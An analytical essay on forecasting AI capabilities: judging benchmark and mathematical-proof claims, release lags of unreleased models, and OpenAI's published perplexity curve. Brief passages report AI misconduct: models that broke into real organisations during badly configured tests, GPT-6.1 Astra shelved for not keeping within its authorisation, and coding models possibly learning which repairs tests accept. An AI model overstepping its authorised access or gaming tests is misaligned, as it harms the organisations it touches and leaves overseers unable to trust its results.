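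In December 2024 a forecaster could reasonably have been 85% sure that some version of o3 had scored 25% under OpenAI's conditions. She should have been much less sure, perhaps 40%, that customers would get a model that scored 25%. By the end of April 2025 she knew they hadn't gotten one. She had no reason to change her belief in the original score much, because nobody outside OpenAI could test the December version.

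### The harness, the budget and the number of attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, which players have to work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context (the record of earlier moves and notes available to the model as it plays).

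ARC Prize published both scores on the same day for the same model, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure progress. The right score for ranking Astra against its rivals is 62.7%, because they might also have done better in harnesses designed by their own makers. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score in the standard harness would mostly measure the difference between the harnesses. But 99.9% is the right score for judging whether an AI system can now learn such games.

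Because ARC Prize ran the tests, both figures deserved high confidence from the first day. They showed much less than some readers assumed. OpenAI wrote that Astra had saturated the benchmark, but ARC Prize made clear that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

A forecaster should also look for the cost and the number of attempts. If a company gives neither, she should suspect that the reported result is the best of several expensive attempts.

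### How much people contributed

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

"Helped to discover" fits almost any contribution, from proofreading to having the central idea. When the announcement came out, a forecaster might have been 90% sure that the enzyme system was real and 50% sure that Claude had supplied an important step of its own. The Copenhagen account gives her no reason to doubt the enzyme system, since four years of laboratory work count in its favour. But she should become less confident that Claude supplied an important step, perhaps 20% sure, because a model that receives other people's findings may only be combining them. Combining findings could still be valuable, but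 it's a different capability from making a discovery.

A dated record of what the scientists typed and what the model replied would settle most of this. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, for example, describes a paper in which the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with no human input. Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts, so other mathematicians could check whether he had given the model hints. The labelling took a lot of work, and it can't fully separate the human's contribution from the model's, because somebody still has to choose the problem and decide which output to keep.

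### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model solves one if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. The original programmers' fixes are public, however, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem called contamination. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

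Suppose a model can repair 70% of unfamiliar faults and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. It scores 100% on the memorised fifth and 70% on the rest, for a total of 76%. The extra six points can easily change the order of the leading models.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject some correct repairs. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who always wrote correct repairs could score as low as 84%. A score of 95% is therefore impressive but also suspicious, because the model may have learned which repairs the tests accept. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. Anyone who had treated the last few points of improvement on it as evidence of faster progress should have removed that evidence from their forecast.

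Testers can reduce contamination by keeping problems private or writing new ones after a model's training ends. Unsolved research problems give better protection, since there is no answer to leak. The problems in the October 2025 episode lacked this protection because their answers were already in print, and they were open only according to Bloom's list.

### A model that outsiders can't use

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a leading benchmark index, before the public could try it. thezvi thought it looked like a large leap over Google's Argon, which was only two weeks older, but was irritated that people might have to wait weeks to use it. Artificial Analysis, the company that compiles the index from many benchmarks, had just moved it to version 5, and the rankings shifted dramatically. A model's position therefore depends partly on which tests the index includes.

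Until outsiders can use a model, they can't try it on their own problems or learn how often it fails at simple tasks. They also can't tell whether it is too slow or expensive for ordinary work, or whether the company will release the version it tested, which OpenAI didn't do with o3. A forecaster might have been 90% sure that Carbon did very well on the tests in the index, but only 55% sure that users would soon prefer it to every other model. Someone guarding against misuse has less reason to wait for a public release, because Carbon existed whether or not the public could use it.

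### Navier–Stokes

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without using the model that produced it, which is unusual for evidence of a new capability. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

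Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that the company had announced the result on a call with reporters. At that point, about 75% was a reasonable probability that the claim was true. OpenAI was less likely to make a false claim that experts would soon be able to refute, but its staff had made the false Erdős claim less than a year before. After the company published a paper and a Lean version of the proof, the probability should have risen to about 95%.

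The documents also showed exactly what OpenAI had proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts several versions of an answer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof covers the versions in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That is enough for the official problem, but it leaves open whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force.

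The Lean code gave the claim most of its credibility. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. People have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, which Lean can't check.

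People also have to check that the code and the written paper contain the same argument, and here the arguments differed. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example of such a mismatch. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof was wrong because it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra produced working Lean code with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that the code worked would have thought the faulty proof was sound.

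Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one step, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker than the paper states. In another place, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. After this study, a forecaster could have been 97% sure that the theorem was true and perhaps 80% sure that every step of the paper was correct.

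None of this checking shows how capable the model is. The budget and the human contribution are more informative. OpenAI's agents worked on every open Millennium problem and several others, using about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models produce) in total. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. One of OpenAI's researchers put the cost at several million dollars, while Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports an allegation that it was about $15 million. Staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising, gave them the solution to an easier problem, and passed the best ideas from one group to another. The proof's strategy also owes a great deal to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

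A leak is also possible. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with the help of OpenAI's models. They alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't check either account.

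On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force. Their paper at first deserved less confidence than OpenAI's theorem, perhaps 75%, because it depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

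In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others.

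Hardly anyone could have read many of the 722 papers in a day, so the three withdrawals (0.4%) can't be taken as an error rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Those results deserved much more trust than the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. For a manuscript picked at random, a forecaster might have put the chance that the main result was correct at 97% if it had a Lean proof and 85% if it didn't.

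Even specialists found the papers hard to read. One mathematician who looked at a paper on a favourite problem of his told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. That colleague also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a response that described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination, according to Information Age. A weaker model's assessment of a stronger model's work is very weak evidence unless it identifies the false step.

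How much the release shows about the model's ability depends on the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised ones, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, the count includes questions that nobody had tried to answer. OpenAI also didn't publish the model's failures, which it says run into the thousands. The success rate would be about 11% with 3,000 failures and 4% with 9,000.

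### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians consider it the most important unsolved problem in their field. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

People have claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis many times, so a forecaster might expect only one in twenty such claims to be right, even from an expert. Suppose she thinks that half of the correct claims, but only one in 2,000 of the false ones, would come with what looks like a complete Lean proof. Seeing such a proof would then raise her probability that the claim is right from 5% to 98%, because the likelihood ratio is 1,000. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that he was "98 or 99 percent certain", according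 to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

By the next day outsiders had checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions, and all of them held:

- The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It came from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
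- The code compiled without errors, and dozens of people obtained the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted every step.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking the proof himself at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and by the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks. By then 99.9% was a fair probability for the theorem, and most of the remaining doubt concerned unforeseen faults in Lean.

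Understanding came more slowly. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that he doesn't prove there. Around the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that nobody had found a fundamental error, though nobody independent had reviewed the long written accounts in full. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page version of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Institute will take much longer to consider a prize. Its rules first require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

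The proof was checked quickly and thoroughly, but the claims made about it were not. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted the figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. MeteoWeb was still giving the larger number more than a week later.

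The proof checkers also can't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying steps he doesn't yet fully understand. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared them to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The announcement didn't name the version of Claude, though MeteoWeb describes it as internal. A forecaster should be confident that this model can do extraordinary mathematics with an expert who has prepared for the problem since his student days. She knows much less about what it would do with an ordinary user or by itself.

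### True claims that people dismissed

People who have seen many exaggerated announcements may dismiss the next one without reading it. In November 2020, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Some structural biologists dismissed the claim as hype because the company had released neither the program nor a full description of how it worked.

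But AlphaFold had been tested independently at CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give entrants proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so AlphaFold could not have trained on the answers. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is considered comparable to an experimental result. A forecaster who knew this should have been about 90% sure of the claim on the day it was announced. In July 2021 DeepMind published the method and the code, so biologists could confirm for themselves that it worked. The sceptics were right that they couldn't use the program at first, but they treated one failed check as if all of them had failed.

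A strong prior can have the same effect. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Nobody can blame a forecaster much for missing something so surprising, but it would have been a mistake to stick to the 10% after the Lean code was public.

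### What each grade of evidence allows a commentator to write

On 26 October, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. This is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists assessed it. The evidence was between a private claim and a public proof, and it would have been sensible to be about 75% confident in the result in the meantime.

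On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, and they published the code, although they said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. OpenAI had picked the committee, but its members publicly endorsed a result that other experts could now test. This should have raised the probability that the claim was true to about 95%.

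| What has happened | Example | What a commentator can write |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have reproduced the result | The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The result as a fact, in her own voice |
| An outsider with access has checked it | The Yang–Mills proof on 10 November | The result with the checkers' names, who chose them and what they did not check |
| The company has measured it | o3's 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024 | "OpenAI reports", with the harness and budget if known, and no ranking against rivals tested differently |
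| Someone has asserted it without a method | Weil's post about the Erdős problems | Only that he said it, with no "solves" in the headline |

The grades govern how a claim is worded and don't translate directly into probabilities. A company's own measurement of a modest improvement may be almost certain to be right, while an outsider with access can still miss a serious flaw in an astonishing result. A commentator can report a claim at the lowest grade and add that she thinks it's probably true, as long as she makes clear that this is her own judgement.

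Different parts of one announcement often belong in different rows. By 22 November a newspaper could state as fact that someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It should have attributed the account of Claude's role to Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It had no basis to tell readers what the model would do for them, because they couldn't use it and Anthropic hadn't said what the proof cost.

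## Estimating how far unreleased models are ahead

In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that nobody outside the company could use. Outsiders had good reason to think the company had a better model than any it was selling, but they couldn't tell how much better. People use "the gap" to mean four different things, and the answer depends partly on which one they mean.

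### Four kinds of gap

The simplest measure of an unreleased model's lead is time. If a laboratory finished training a model in June and hasn't released it by September, the model is three months ahead. But three months can bring a lot of progress or hardly any, so a forecaster also wants to know the difference in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough scale for measuring it.

Models with the same date can differ in capability. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal Anthropic models on METR's chart share dates with public models. dprkay takes the internal models to be different checkpoints (saved versions) of the same models as the public ones. The internal and public versions differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's own version of the index, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year.

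A lab can also get better results from the same model by using more computing power on each task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy, at a very high cost per puzzle. ARC Prize later confirmed that the version of o3 OpenAI released did worse. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 reached only 65.7% in August 2025, at 51 cents per puzzle, so OpenAI's customers couldn't buy a model that matched the o3-preview result eight months after OpenAI showed it.

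Charts of such results can make extra spending look like a better model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axis of these charts is logarithmic. If a score rises by five points for every tenfold increase in computing power, gaining ten points takes a hundred times as much computing power. The paper adds that such a chart gives little indication of whether a model reasons more cleverly or just makes more attempts.

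The laboratories have the computing power for those attempts. thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI's figure that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much the staff use the models, not how good the models are.

Employees may also be able to use a version with fewer safeguards. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 with training, checks that run while the model writes, signals from the user's account, and different levels of access for different users. If the public version refuses to look for a flaw in a program, a customer might conclude that the model can't find one, even though someone with approved access could get the answer from it.

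Bigger budgets and looser safeguards can put insiders ahead even on the day a model is released, when the public has the same model. So when an engineer tells a friend that the model at work is "much better", the friend should ask whether the public model could produce the same results with more money and fewer restrictions.

### How long laboratories have held models back

AI labs seldom publish the date they finished a model, so most known release lags are measured from some other event. The dates for three of the best-known cases come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives the dates when outside testers got access. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results.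 News reports give only a minimum lag for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI was already warning about the unreleased model's hacking ability on 7 August 2026 and began the rollout on 3 September.

| Model | The count starts | The count stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Testers get early versions, March 2024 | Release, 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
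| o1 | Q*, its forerunner, exists by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o1-preview | METR gets access, 3 September 2024 | Release, 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | METR gets a first version, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK testers start, 13 November 2025 | Release, 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research gets a first version, 24 January 2026 | Release, 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
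| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | Anthropic publishes test results, without a general release | 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discusses it publicly, 7 August 2026 | First customers, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |

The two rows for o1 show how much the starting event matters. The ten months run from when the research, which reporters knew as Q*, is first known to have existed until the release of a product, so they don't imply that a finished o1 sat unused for that long. The nine days start when METR received a nearly launch-ready version, so they leave out most of the time OpenAI had the model. The lag a forecaster wants, from when staff find a model useful to when the public can use it, is somewhere in between.

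Even when a company's chief executive says when a model was trained, the lag between training and release can remain uncertain by months. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. The company had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and he didn't specify which he meant. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from two to nine months.

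These cases are also a biased sample. GPT-4 and o1 are famous partly because OpenAI kept them secret for so long. The shortest lags in the table are short because they are counted from the start of outside testing, which comes late. miclchen could include only models for which someone had disclosed how long testers had access.

If a developer never releases a model, there is no release lag to record. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten models, releases seven of them after two months, and has still not released the other three after eight months. The average lag of the released models is two months. Including the time the other three have waited raises the average to 3.8 months, and the average keeps rising until the laboratory releases them or gives up on them.

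The gap also depends on how recently the laboratory released a model. If a laboratory finishes a better model every three months and releases each one five months later, its newest internal model is three months newer than its newest public one for the first month after each release, and six months newer for the next two. The average gap is five months, the same as the release lag, but an estimate made just after a release should be lower than one made a month later.

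### The case for short lags

Buck and Anders think that AI companies now release most models soon after they finish training and testing them, because waiting would use up their lead over competitors. If a new model will be better than its rivals for four months, a company that holds it back for two loses half the time in which it can sell the best model on the market. OpenAI had a large lead when it finished GPT-4, which it released seven months later. Buck and Anders doubt that it could hold back a leading model for that long now.

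They estimate that having all of one company's private information would give about two and a half months of foresight. That information includes safety methods and how models are trained, so the figure isn't an estimate of the lag itself. They wrote before Anthropic or OpenAI faced government limits on releases, and the lag for Mythos was already hard to interpret. Anthropic published the model's test results a month after staff began using it, so outsiders learned roughly what it could do but couldn't use it.

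The argument depends on close competition, and Buck and Anders explain how it could reverse. If one company's models speed up its research so much that it gets far ahead, it can keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival, and it would have less reason to use scarce chips to serve customers. On this view, outsiders are likely to know least about the best models when progress is fastest.

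### What has strained it

Governments can delay a model's public release regardless of competition. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol*, the US government explicitly directed OpenAI to do this, and OpenAI complained that such a process kept the best tools from developers and from people defending computer systems. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market at the time under an export-control directive.

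For several weeks before GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release, its lag was zero for companies on the approved list but still growing for everyone else. The restriction on Fable 5 also reduced the pressure on OpenAI to release the model, since a company loses less by waiting if its main rival can't sell either.

A laboratory may also hold back a model it doesn't trust. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved October's planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A forecaster who used only the competition argument would have expected OpenAI to release it anyway.

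But the delay may have made little difference to the public. In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, outsiders got the same abilities about a month later than planned. GPT-6.1 was shelved, so it has no release lag to measure, but the lag for its abilities may have been quite short.

Incidents sometimes reveal that a model exists before its developer chooses to announce it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models was internal. Such a report shows that the model existed by a certain date and could do at least some hacking. It is a poor guide to how well the model would do other work, because companies report harmful incidents but not ordinary tasks.

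The Navier–Stokes proof gives another minimum estimate of the lead. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, produced it. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September, so if gw is right, staff were using something close to GPT-6.2 at least seven weeks before its release.

### OpenAI publishes its own curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which contains data that outsiders almost never see. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, showed how well its base models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text, including one it had not released. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later training turns it into an assistant that can follow instructions and work through problems.

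The measure is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

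If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the negative natural logarithms would be 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average 1.07. A lower average means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to this average, here about 2.9, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The table combines the post's figures with those in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexities follow from the formula.

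| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open maths problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing questions, one after another |
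| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, though Pachocki expects new abilities |

These small differences compound across tokens. If a line of code has 20 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct line, on average, about 20 times the probability that a model at 0.91 does, because e^(0.15 × 20) is about 20.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the unreleased model is a further step below GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's perplexity chart. This is unusually direct evidence of a gap between released and unreleased models, because OpenAI had only just released GPT-6.2 and already had a base model that predicted its code better.

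Pachocki wanted the figures to support a policy. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He thinks AI research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The proposal gave OpenAI a reason to publish a steep curve, but publishing it also put the company at a disadvantage, since its competitors can now see where it stands.

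Other companies soon published their own data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

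### How fast the curve is falling

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. ("Pretraining loss" is another name for the same quantity.)

The rate determines how many months a distance on the chart represents. If the unreleased model were 0.02 below GPT-6.2, the gap would be about seven weeks of progress at the new rate but eleven months at the old rate.

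gw thinks Cotra and Denain should have considered a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then used computing power it had been unable to use well before. If so, the steep stretch is a laboratory catching up with where it should have been, and it will end when the backlog does.

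The published values fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at 0.91, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. That is an average fall of roughly 0.04 a year, a quarter of the recent rate. But the values also fit a real acceleration that happened to start after a period of slow progress. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Only values from later models can distinguish the two explanations.

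### What the measure leaves out

thezvi points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexities, although OpenAI released them 14 months apart. Log-perplexity also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved greatly in that time, so most of the progress must have come after pretraining, especially from teaching them to reason step by step. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A laboratory could therefore have an unreleased model that is well ahead of its public one but has the same log-perplexity.

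Comparing laboratories is even harder. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tested 19 models from five families and found that differences in tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can change measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. Differences in training data also distort the comparison, because a model trained on text that resembles the test will do well on it, whether or not it is better at anything else. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), a study of small models, therefore did not compare models by their loss on a fixed text. It found that better data had contributed about three times as much as better model designs to the efficiency gains since 2019.

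Microsoft's 0.819 could understate MAI-2's ability, because OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code from having seen more in the same style. It could also overstate MAI-2's ability, because Microsoft may have trained on an unusually large amount of code. Suleyman himself says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

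Models are hard to compare even within OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokeniser split a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's average loss was 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new one splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 910 / 900, or 1.01. A newer model that improved on this and reached 0.91 would then appear no better than GPT-4. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it hasn't, the change could explain part of the long flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026, which came two years later.

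Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Such an artefact could arise if OpenAI had put much more code into its training data in 2026, because its models would have become better at predicting code without improving as much elsewhere. Scores for the same models on ordinary prose would help settle this.

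Log-perplexity also has a floor above zero, because some of what programmers write, such as the name of a variable, is arbitrary and no model can predict it all. Nobody knows where that floor is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as saying that progress near the floor will seem to slow while "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence".

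### Does loss predict particular abilities?

An average over all tokens can hide a large improvement on the few that matter most. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text are difficult steps in an argument, and a new model gives the correct token at each step a probability of 50%, up from 10% for the old model. Log-perplexity falls by only 0.016, but the chance of getting five such steps right in a row rises from one in 100,000 to about 3%. The same fall of 0.016 could also come from predicting spaces and brackets slightly better, which would make the model hardly any more useful.

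Loss seems to track general strength within one company's models. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though he sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark scores directly from the training budget. A simple formula worked on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed. This is evidence that progress on known tests is fairly regular, but a forecaster outside the laboratory doesn't know the budget either.

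New abilities are harder to predict than general strength. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. OpenAI matched them afterwards, and with 13 models, any ability that appeared would have some value at which it appeared first. So a forecaster who learned that an unreleased model had reached 0.70 should expect it to be stronger than GPT-6.2 in general, but would have little basis for saying that it could, for example, design a drug.

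### An estimate from outside

For most laboratories and most dates there is no such curve, so the forecaster has to start from release lags. As an illustration, she might give 40% to a lag of two months, which close competition would produce, 40% to five months, which allows for government restrictions or long safety testing, and 20% to nine months, which is in the range of the lags for GPT-4 and o1. For the pace of progress, she uses 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 1.25 points a month, which is between the recent estimates of 14 and 16.4 points a year.

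| Lag | Weight | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5 months | 40% | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 9 months | 20% | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| Weighted mean, 4.6 months | | 5.75 | 11.5 |

The mean gap is about 6 points, so the typical unreleased model would be ahead of its public counterpart by roughly three quarters of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which was about 8 points. By the five-point rule of thumb, its time horizon would be a little over twice as long. This would be a noticeable improvement, but customers have already seen several of similar size.

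If progress inside the labs runs twice as fast, the mean gap doubles to 11.5 points and the time horizon is almost five times as long. This assumes the lags stay the same, but they might not. Faster progress makes models outdated sooner, so competition could also halve the lags, which would bring the gap back to about 6 points. If the leader stops worrying about its rivals, the lags would grow too, and the nine-month row would deserve much more weight.

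She should adjust the weights as news comes in. For instance, after the report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, she might move 20 percentage points from the two-month lag to the nine-month one. This would raise the mean lag to six months and the gap, at the normal pace, to 7.5 points. After the release of GPT-6.2, she should move most of that weight back.

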